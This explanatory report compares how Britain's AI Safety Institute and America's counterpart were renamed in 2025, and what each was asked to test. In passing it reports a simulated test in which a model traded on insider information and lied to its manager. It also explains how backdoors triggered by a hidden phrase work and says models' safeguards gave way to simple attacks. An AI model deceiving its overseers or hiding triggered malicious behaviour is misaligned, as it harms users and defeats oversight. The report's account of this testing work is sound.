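# The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes in 2025

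## What were the two institutes before 2025?

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each launched an AI safety institute, a small technical body inside government that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Both governments have since dropped the word "safety" from the names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute (the American centre, from here on) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and took a third name in autumn 2026. Judging whether the work also changed, and whether Britain was following the United States, requires knowing what the two bodies did before they were renamed.

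### Two foundings in one week

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. At a meeting in Downing Street the following month, Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test new models for dangers before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). When Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the Taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had only one AI researcher, as he recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

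Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). A week later, on the second day of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, her department, DSIT, published the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. DSIT listed four subjects for early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals and attackers; effects on society, including bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and loss of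 control, meaning harm from a system that acts outside effective human oversight.

In the week of the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced an American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. Its remit leaned towards NIST's usual work. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models, but also develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for outside researchers.

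Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped drive the executive order while working at the White House, became the U.S. institute's first director in February 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Kelly, 2024), her slide presentation from that June, describes plans to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) directly, with an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. That priority predates the second Trump administration by about seven months.

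### Staff, money and powers

Both institutes were small, but the British one had much more money. In his February progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers at the British institute and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May there were more than 30. The institute's advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, so it had ties to the security services well before its name included "security".

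DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, around $65 million, when he interviewed Kelly for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Congress set aside $10 million to start the American centre in fiscal 2024, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. NIST's whole budget fell by more than a tenth at the same time, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. TIME called the British budget about ten times the American one, but it seems to have compared Britain's £100 million start-up sum with an American yearly figure. Britain's annual budget was six or seven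 times the American one.

The size of the American centre's staff is less clear. Fortune (2025) included them among NIST's roughly 3,400 employees and gave no separate figure. The centre also had a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other groups to provide outside expertise.

Neither institute was created by statute. The British institute was part of DSIT. The American institute depended on Biden's direction to the Commerce Department and the $10 million from Congress. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the institute survived, as Fortune pointed out, but the document defining the duties it supported was no longer in force.

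Neither institute was a regulator. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the British institute would not be one and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. Kelly told CSIS that the American institute was "not a regulatory organization". Biden's order put one requirement on industry, that companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But the power to enforce it belonged to another arm of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had not finished its rules by July 2024.

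Testing therefore depended on what developers chose to hand over. Hogarth reported that nine companies agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing before and after release. TIME's reconstruction of the bargaining shows how little leverage Britain had. Officials first asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused, and the officials dropped the request once they realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned. Another worry was that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves.

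The American institute got access to models later, in August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda covered major new models before and after release. They were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already questioned the voluntary approach in May, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

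### How an evaluation works

The British institute, UK AISI, set out its method in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Before the model arrives, testers write their tasks, scoring rules and even a draft of the report, because a developer may leave them little time before launch. For a good test, the institute wants the developer to give it access to both the version the public will get and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks). It wants this access because testers can learn something about the safeguards from a refusal, but not what the model could do for somebody who got past them.

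Testers run the quickest tests first. Automated question sets and computer challenges take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the scores suggest a jump over earlier models in a dangerous field, staff spend another week or two probing by hand and devising new attacks. If the findings are worrying, specialists carry out full red-teaming, in which they try to get harmful help out of the model. Testers may also run trials comparing people attempting a task with the AI and people using only ordinary tools such as web search. This stage can take several weeks. The institute described the whole sequence as an ideal it was still working towards. Experts mark the answers, or a second AI model does so after calibration against experts' marks, and testers compare the scores with those of people or earlier models.

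The results go to the developer, before launch if time allows, so that it can fix weak safeguards. They also inform government officials. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), UK AISI committed to publishing "a select portion" of its results and restricting proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. TIME observed in January 2025 that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them. Models do not pass or fail the tests, and when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model that December, they warned against reading it as a verdict on whether o1 was safe or fit for release.

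### "Safety" and "security"

DSIT defined both "AI safety" and "AI security" in the institute's founding paper. "AI safety" meant understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" had the much narrower meaning of protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. DSIT included both in the institute's scope from the start. Officials also used "security" to mean national security, as when DSIT argued that only governments could run some tests because only they held the secret knowledge required.

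A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon is a safety problem and plainly a national-security problem too. A hiring tool that marks down applicants from poorer families is a safety problem on DSIT's definition, because it does social and economic harm, but it isn't a security problem, because nobody has attacked the tool and the nation is in no danger. An institute that confined itself to security could therefore stop working on the hiring tool while still working on the chatbot.

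The American definition of safety was about as broad on paper. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarises the department's May 2024 strategy as covering risks to individual rights as well as to national security and public safety. In practice, Kelly drew a narrower boundary that left problems such as biased hiring tools mostly to other regulators. Kelly said in the CSIS interview that existing regulators already had authority over the use of AI in lending and employment decisions, and that the centre concentrated on the underlying frontier models.

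### What the British institute tested in 2023 and 2024

Any claim that the British institute carried on as before needs a baseline. The published record, though partial, gives a reasonable one.

For the Bletchley summit, the team and its partners prepared demonstrations, which UK AISI wrote up in February 2024. Several concerned misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Staff gave language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Working with the firm Faculty AI, they found that basic prompting could immediately break a model's safeguards. Other demonstrations concerned loss of control. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio and told it that insider trading was illegal, then gave it an inside tip and news that the company it was trading for was in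 trouble. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its simulated manager about it.

The institute also ran a test of bias, closely related to the hiring tool, in which a model gave career advice to invented teenagers. When a teenager liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead. The institute said the demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

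Its first technical results followed in May 2024, in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). Staff had tested five publicly available models, whose names they withheld:

- On hacking, the best models solved more than half of 83 challenges written for high-school students and struggled with 12 written for university students.
- On chemistry and biology, most models did about as well as experts with PhDs or similar experience on more than 600 questions, although the experts had web search and up to an hour for each.
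- As agents working without supervision, two models completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take a person under an hour. None completed a long one, of the kind that could take a person more than four hours.
- Under simple attacks on their safeguards, all the models gave way at least once in five attempts on almost every harmful question.

These scores were soon out of date. UK AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, and complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The choice of subjects matters more than the scores for the question of continuity, and the subjects in May 2024 were misuse, agents and safeguards. The institute gave no results on bias or other effects on society then, although it said research on how AI affects its users was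 under way.

Testing before release had begun by February 2024. *Our First Year*, written that November by Ilott, the institute's director, and Leung, its chief technology officer, reports that the institute had tested 16 models in all. TIME identified three that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of TIME's sources said that the Gemini test had found no significant new risks. By October 2024 the team responsible for research on society had also taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation", so the institute had begun to move some of its work towards crime and public order more than three months before it changed its name.

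### Labour's plan for a statute

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to give the institute the legal basis it lacked. That month's King's Speech, the annual list of intended laws, included a plan for new legislation. According to a written answer to the UK Parliament, the legislation would place requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models and give the institute "a permanent remit".

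Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, gave details in November. He said the voluntary code on testing was "working", according to *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, a Financial Times report reposted on Slashdot. But he wanted to make such agreements legally binding and to turn the institute from a directorate of DSIT into an arm's-length body. Tech Monitor reported that he intended to legislate in 2025. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan as a critical step towards the "power and independence" the institute needed.

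It is less clear how much power ministers intended the institute to have. Kyle told lawmakers in December that the law would be no stricter than the voluntary code, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises the government's reply to a Commons committee, which presented the statute as a way to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. That is hard to reconcile with a promise of binding rules, unless the law was to make companies accept testing while the institute remained an evaluator with no power to punish them. On 3 February 2025, eleven days before the institute changed its name, the government still promised to bind the leading developers and to strengthen "the role of the AI Safety Institute", according to a statement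 on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records.

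## What did Britain announce in February 2025?

On Friday 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and military leaders, that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Four official texts explain the change. Two are from that day. They are the speech, which DSIT published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and a UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The other two are from 24 February. They are a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, and his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

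The texts share many sentences, but they differ on how much was changing, and some leave out points that others make.

| | Press release, 14 Feb | Speech, 14 Feb | Letter, 24 Feb | Statement, 24 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse team | "will also launch" | "today, we are also launching" | "have also launched" | "will also launch" |
| Testing models from any country | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
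| Work with the defence laboratory | "will also partner" | "will collaborate" | "collaborate closely" | "will partner" |
| Bias and freedom of speech | "will not focus on" | "not looking into", "not deciding" | "will not focus on" | "doesn't centre on" |
| Risks from AI systems themselves | Absent | Present, "catastrophic" | Present | Present |
| The work "won't change" | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |

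In the release, the letter and the statement, the government explained the new name by the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and each time gave the same examples: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT had used "AI security" differently in the institute's founding paper, to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. A fraudster who clones someone's voice, by contrast, is attacking a person with an AI system that is working normally. By the 2023 definitions, most of the AI Security Institute's planned work still counts as safety.

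### A team for crime

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In the release, the government named only one subject for the team, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had announced earlier that month that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for that purpose. In Munich, Kyle said that reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes it, had quadrupled in a year. He also described a fraud in which criminals stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to imitate bank officials on a video call.

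The institute's team on societal effects had already taken on criminal misuse by October 2024. Kyle gave the subject its own team and a partner responsible for policing.

The institute was still staffing the team in July 2025, when UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that it was advertising for someone to lead the criminal misuse work, almost five months after Kyle had launched the team. The team may have had a leader before then, and some of its work was clearly under way. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the post that carried the advertisement, divides the work into three parts. One is risk modelling, in which staff pick a type of crime and look for the stages at which AI could help a criminal most, whether by making an attempt more likely to succeed or by letting one person target many more victims.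 Another is technical research, in which they measure how much help models really give. By then they had developed tests, including tests of generated images, audio and video, and had built software to search anonymised, publicly available records of chatbot use for signs of misuse. They also had specialists play the part of criminals. They were still planning tests of consumer apps built on AI models.

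Work on the third part, interventions, had hardly begun. The institute was still "exploring" what developers or government might do, and expected no single measure to be enough. The AI Security Institute has since listed criminal misuse among its research priorities, along with cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and risks from autonomous systems.

### Models from any country

Kyle also told the conference that he had instructed the institute to take "a leading role" in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed". An open model has published weights, so anyone can download and run it, while a closed model stays on the developer's servers. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously and did not name any country as a concern, but earlier in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, as an example of how suddenly the technology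 can change.

DSIT had already said in 2023 that the institute would consider open-source systems as well as restricted ones, but the explicit order to test foreign models was new. The order applied to the institute and placed no duty on developers, so in practice it mostly concerned open models, which testers can download without asking. To test a closed model, they would still need the developer's consent, as they did with the American companies, and a Chinese company had less reason to give it.

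Kyle said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. The founding paper had promised that the institute would make its work "available to the world", but the institute had already narrowed that promise in 2024, when it said it would publish only a selection of its results.

Kyle also assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and not "a blocker to innovation". This was no concession, because the institute had never had the power to keep a model off the market. More strikingly, none of the four texts mentions the planned law on testing, which the government had still been promising eleven days earlier, though the institute's relaunch was an obvious occasion to mention it. Kyle's assurance doesn't show that he had abandoned the plan, because a law could have made testing compulsory without giving the testers a veto.

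### Was the defence partnership new?

In Munich, Kyle said that the institute "will collaborate" with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI. Dual-use capabilities are knowledge and skills that serve both peaceful research and weapons. He presented this as a response to risks that required immediate action. Ten days later, in the letter to Onwurah, he wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl on the same subject. He began that paragraph by saying the institute "will continue" to work with partners across government. The written statement of the same day, however, again used the future tense for the collaboration with Dstl.

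Kyle's use of the future tense is weak evidence that anything he announced was new. In the statement, he said the institute "will partner" with bodies including Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute was already working with the last two. Lord Vallance, a minister in Kyle's department, had described that collaboration to Parliament on 6 January (Vallance, 2025, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*).

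Dstl and the institute had also been in contact before February. Both were among the founding partners of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government set up in November 2024, with an initial £8 million, to study the effects of AI on national security (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). A year earlier, DSIT had said the institute would draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community". This does not establish that Dstl and the institute were already testing models together, and the four texts give no starting date. Most likely, Kyle announced a relationship that already existed and perhaps gave it a more definite task.

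The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, promptly objected to the partnership. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, took it as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, at a time when the big AI companies were announcing military work. Khlaaf argued that the models are unsafe for such uses because they have security weaknesses that are hard to patch, and because an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the British institute might investigate these risks, but feared that it would do so superficially and give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation of the kind that engineers apply to safety-critical systems, insulated from partnerships with industry.

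Khlaaf knew the institute's work first-hand, having led the security firm Trail of Bits' collaboration in 2023 with the body that became the institute, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). Still, Kyle had announced a study of what models could do for someone making weapons, and he did not say that the institute would approve models for use by the armed forces, so the objection only partly applies. The two are hard to separate, though, because a defence laboratory that learns what a model can do also learns what it might do for its own ministry. The point about independence holds whichever kind of testing Dstl does. The government does not appear to have answered Khlaaf publicly. Kyle's letter to Onwurah, written ten days after the announcement, discusses the work with Dstl but does not address the criticism.

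### Bias and freedom of speech

In all four texts, bias and freedom of speech fall outside the institute's focus, but the texts differ on whether this was a change. In the release, the UK government said the institute "will not focus" on them, which reads as a decision about the future. In the speech and the written statement, Kyle used the present tense, as if the institute had never dealt with them. He went furthest in the statement, where he claimed that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

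That is close to the truth for freedom of speech, which was not among the subjects that DSIT listed for evaluation in 2023. The nearest items were disinformation and manipulation. The list did include bias and systemic discrimination, and the institute had tested for bias in its career-advice demonstration. The Frontier AI Taskforce had also arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to join it and develop "social evaluations" of frontier models.

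In Munich, Kyle gave a reason of sorts for the exclusion when he said the institute's staff were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists and not politicians. Scientists can measure how often a model recommends diplomacy to richer and to poorer teenagers, but deciding how large a gap is unfair, and what a developer must do about it, is a political judgement. Kyle's argument is a good reason to keep the institute out of such judgements, but the exclusion in the release and the letter also covers measurement.

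In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms if the AI Security Institute no longer dealt with them. In the letter, Kyle pointed to two other programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither description includes testing frontier models for bias before or after release, which the AI Security Institute was well placed to do because developers gave it access.

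The four texts don't mention much of the 2023 societal programme, including privacy, psychological effects, and trust in democratic institutions. Kyle didn't say whether the institute would keep or drop these, though the letter's phrase "issues such as bias or freedom of speech" could cover other issues too. UKTN reported that the institute had also dropped copyright, but none of the four texts mentions it.

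### Loss of control stayed

All four texts say that work on chemical, biological and cyber risks continued, and it did. Loss of control is the more telling case because it can happen without an enemy or criminal, so it has the least to do with what people ordinarily mean by security.

Kyle began the Munich speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He later said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He also said the institute's scientists were studying how AI could undermine human control, listing this straight after weapons and cyber-attacks. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come from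 the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Britain had commissioned that series of reports at Bletchley, and DSIT had assigned the institute to house its secretariat.

The letter and the statement repeat the warning from Bengio's report in milder terms. Kyle left out the word "catastrophic" when he told Parliament that the country must not ignore such risks.

Much of the coverage missed that the institute would still study the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Slashdot's *UK Drops 'Safety' From Its AI Body, Inks Partnership With Anthropic* reposted a TechCrunch report that the institute would shift from subjects like existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and bias to "a focus on cybersecurity". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. The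 press release probably explains the mistake. It covers weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse but doesn't mention loss of control, so a journalist who relied on it alone couldn't have known that this work would continue. The government wrote the release and is partly to blame for the impression it left.

### "The work won't change"

In the release, Kyle says that the institute's work "won't change, but this renewed focus will ensure" that citizens are protected. Elsewhere the UK government called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset". Taken literally, the claim that the work won't change is wrong, because the same release adds a team and drops bias as a subject. For that reason, The Independent set the claim beside the removal of bias.

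Kyle may have meant, more loosely, that the existing projects on weapons, hacking and safeguards would continue. The institute's technical results of May 2024 make this believable, because they included nothing on bias. At least one critic thought the announcement changed too little. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk when it could have built an institute to spread good practice in using AI.

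Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also claimed continuity in the release. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said. His first progress report, published by the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, supports much of this. It gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as its two examples of growing risk, and said national-security officials sat on the advisory board because several of the risks "touch areas of national security". But when Rishi Sunak launched the institute, The Independent recalled, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Hogarth was therefore right about the emphasis, but Kyle's "always" in the written statement went too far.

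So the institute's stated remit became narrower but still included the work behind most of its published results. "Reset" is too strong a word for that change. The four texts don't show whether staff or money moved, because they contain no budget, headcount or list of projects to be closed.

### The Anthropic agreement

The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic. Several outlets put both items in one headline, including Fortune in Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform public services* (2025). The two had different purposes. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February, the day before the speech. The government credited the agreement to a new Sovereign AI unit, not to the institute.

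The memorandum's main subject is how AI could improve the way people find government information and use public services online. The two sides also intended to explore scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models in the economy. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves future purchasing decisions open. The one clause about the institute only continues its existing research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic's own announcement also presents public services as the new venture and testing as continuing work. Anthropic later reported that DSIT had chosen it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work.

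The agreement is therefore weak evidence of why Kyle changed the institute's name, but it is relevant to Khlaaf's demand that evaluators be insulated from industry partnerships. From February 2025 DSIT was both testing Anthropic's models for dangers, through the institute, and exploring how to use them in public services. The memorandum contains no provision for keeping these two activities separate.

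## What did the United States announce in June 2025, and how did it differ?

When Kyle spoke in Munich in February, the American institute still had its original name, but it had lost its first director and the executive order behind its work. The Trump administration did not announce its plans for the institute until 3 June.

### From January to May

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, the day he took office. The Federal Register published its replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 31 January. In section 5, which CustomsMobile reproduces, Trump told his advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and cryptocurrency to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The American institute was an obvious candidate for review because the government had launched it to carry out that order (Whitford, 2025,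 *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*).

Elizabeth Kelly left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident the institute's future was "bright". Dastin, covering her departure for Reuters, wrote that it was unclear what the new administration wanted to do with the institute.

The centre's staff then missed the Paris AI summit of 10 and 11 February, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul. According to Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*, the administration cancelled their trips and sent officials from the White House science office, with Vice President JD Vance leading the delegation. Reuters' sources cautioned that the Commerce Department was probably still in transition after the inauguration, which could explain the cancellations without a deliberate snub. The administration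 cancelled the Homeland Security Department's trips too, which supports this explanation. The United States also still chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the sources thought other American delegates might join the network's discussions in Paris.

Meanwhile the administration was cutting the federal workforce through its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The centre "narrowly" escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. A June bulletin from NIST (2025) lists acting heads for finance, legal affairs, facilities, workplace safety and the coordination of standards. This suggests that the agency was short of permanent managers, though it doesn't show how many people had left. Axios reported that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms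 Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, noted that the president's outline budget would maintain funding for AI research. Both can be true, since AI is a small part of what NIST does.

On 29 May, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership within days, according to two sources. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the centre kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. So "safety" was still in the planned name less than a week before the announcement, and more than three months after Britain had dropped the word. This is evidence against the idea that the two governments agreed in February to drop it together.

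### Lutnick's statement

On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The headline also called the centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

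This complaint was wrong about the institute, which had never regulated anyone and whose testing agreements Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntarily. It fits Biden's order better. In its opening paragraph, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* named "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse, and Republicans had long attacked government work on disinformation as censorship.

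The department said that Lutnick planned to "reform" the institute, and NIST later wrote that he had "re-established" it. Either way, the centre stayed inside NIST, and Lutnick announced no new law, money or staff. He made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and gave it six functions:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
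2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how far foreign systems are spreading, and how the international competition stands.
4. Look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" arising from adversaries' systems.
5. Work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods of testing and on the tests themselves.
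6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The first two mostly continue the institute's existing work. Biden's revoked order, as published on GovInfo, had called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* also described guidance and testing as continuing work.

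The list omits some of the original programme. Nextgov recalled that in March 2024 Kelly had emphasised watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. Lutnick mentioned neither watermarking nor the test environments that the Commerce Department had promised outside researchers in 2023, and he did not commit the centre to publishing its results. He may have meant to keep some of this work under the broad heading of guidelines and best practices, but the six functions do not explicitly require it.

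### What is a "demonstrable" risk?

Under the second function, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not define the phrase, but it probably covers dangerous capabilities that a model shows in tests, since the purpose of testing is to find a danger before anybody exploits it. Testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice network, for example, or ask it to plan a laboratory procedure and have specialists mark the answer. The department was presumably contrasting such risks with ones that depend on a forecast, such as the risk that some future system will escape human control.

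The contrast is less clear in practice. Both kinds of test require testers to judge what a result in a controlled setting implies outside it. Apollo Research's insider-trading experiment does not prove that a model would break the law at a real bank, nor does a high score on questions about pathogens prove that a novice could make one. The department also left its list open with the words "such as", which officials could cite either to justify studying loss of control or to justify avoiding it.

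Tests can demonstrate bias too, as the British institute's career-advice test had shown. But bias falls outside the second function because that function's tests must concern risks to national security.

Kelly had already put national security first, so the choice of the three named fields was not new. The restriction to "unclassified" tests matters more in practice. Some tests of weapons knowledge need classified information to set the questions or mark the answers. The centre would not lead those, although its fifth function gives it a way to work with the agencies that do.

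### Adversaries' models

Two of the centre's six functions concern foreign AI, and they involve different kinds of work. One of them, the third on the list, is to compare how capable American and adversary systems are and find out who is adopting foreign ones. This is closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing, since a model can be powerful and popular without being dangerous to its users.

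The fourth function concerns whether an adversary's model is safe to use, and the department singled out "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when something triggers it. A coding model might write sound programs until a request contains a certain phrase, then insert a weakness that an attacker can use later. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to include the trigger. Having the model's weights helps, since testers can then examine its internal workings and run as many trials as they like, but the weights are numbers with no labels to show what they do.

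"Malign foreign influence" is vaguer. It could cover a model that repeats its home government's position on a territorial dispute. To test for that, the centre's staff would have to decide which answers were propaganda, an odd task given that the announcement began by condemning censorship. Kyle wanted to keep British scientists out of political judgements of this kind.

Lutnick named no adversary, though the later assessments on NIST's news page concern the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Kyle had given the British institute a similar but more neutral instruction, to test models from any country. Under Lutnick's wording, the fourth function does not cover a backdoor that a disloyal employee or a spy could plant in an American model. The centre would have to pursue that through its general work on security.

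### Opposing regulation abroad

The sixth function is the clearest break with the old institute because it involves opposing laws that allied governments want to pass. Nextgov described it as a new international focus. Under Kelly, the institute had talked to those governments about agreeing on how to test models and giving companies a level playing field across countries, which was also good for American business.

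The department did not say which foreign rules it meant. The European Union's AI Act was the obvious target, and Vance had warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Britain's planned law on testing could have been another target, because it would have applied mostly to American companies. If ministers had gone ahead with it, the American institute, the British institute's closest foreign partner, would have had instructions to help resist any part that the US government thought burdensome.

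A measurement agency's scientists can help in such disputes by telling trade officials that a test required by a foreign law measures nothing of value, or by proposing a cheaper one. But other governments listen to NIST largely because they believe its measurements are impartial. They have more reason to doubt an office's finding that an American model is safe when that office is also responsible for keeping foreign rules off American models.

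### The two mandates side by side

The British entries below come from the four texts of February 2025, and the American ones from Lutnick's statement.

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | In the speech, letter and written statement, but not the press release | Absent |
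| Foreign models | Test models from any country, "open or closed" | Assess adversaries' capabilities, security weaknesses, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Crime | New criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Absent |
| Standards | No role announced | Voluntary standards with industry; American dominance of international standards |
| Industry | Testing is "not a barrier to market access" | "Primary point of contact" in government; voluntary agreements |
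| Regulation abroad | No role announced | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" |

The two governments agreed on the weapons and hacking risks, which both institutes had been working on before either was renamed. Otherwise, the Commerce Department's announcement had little in common with Kyle's.

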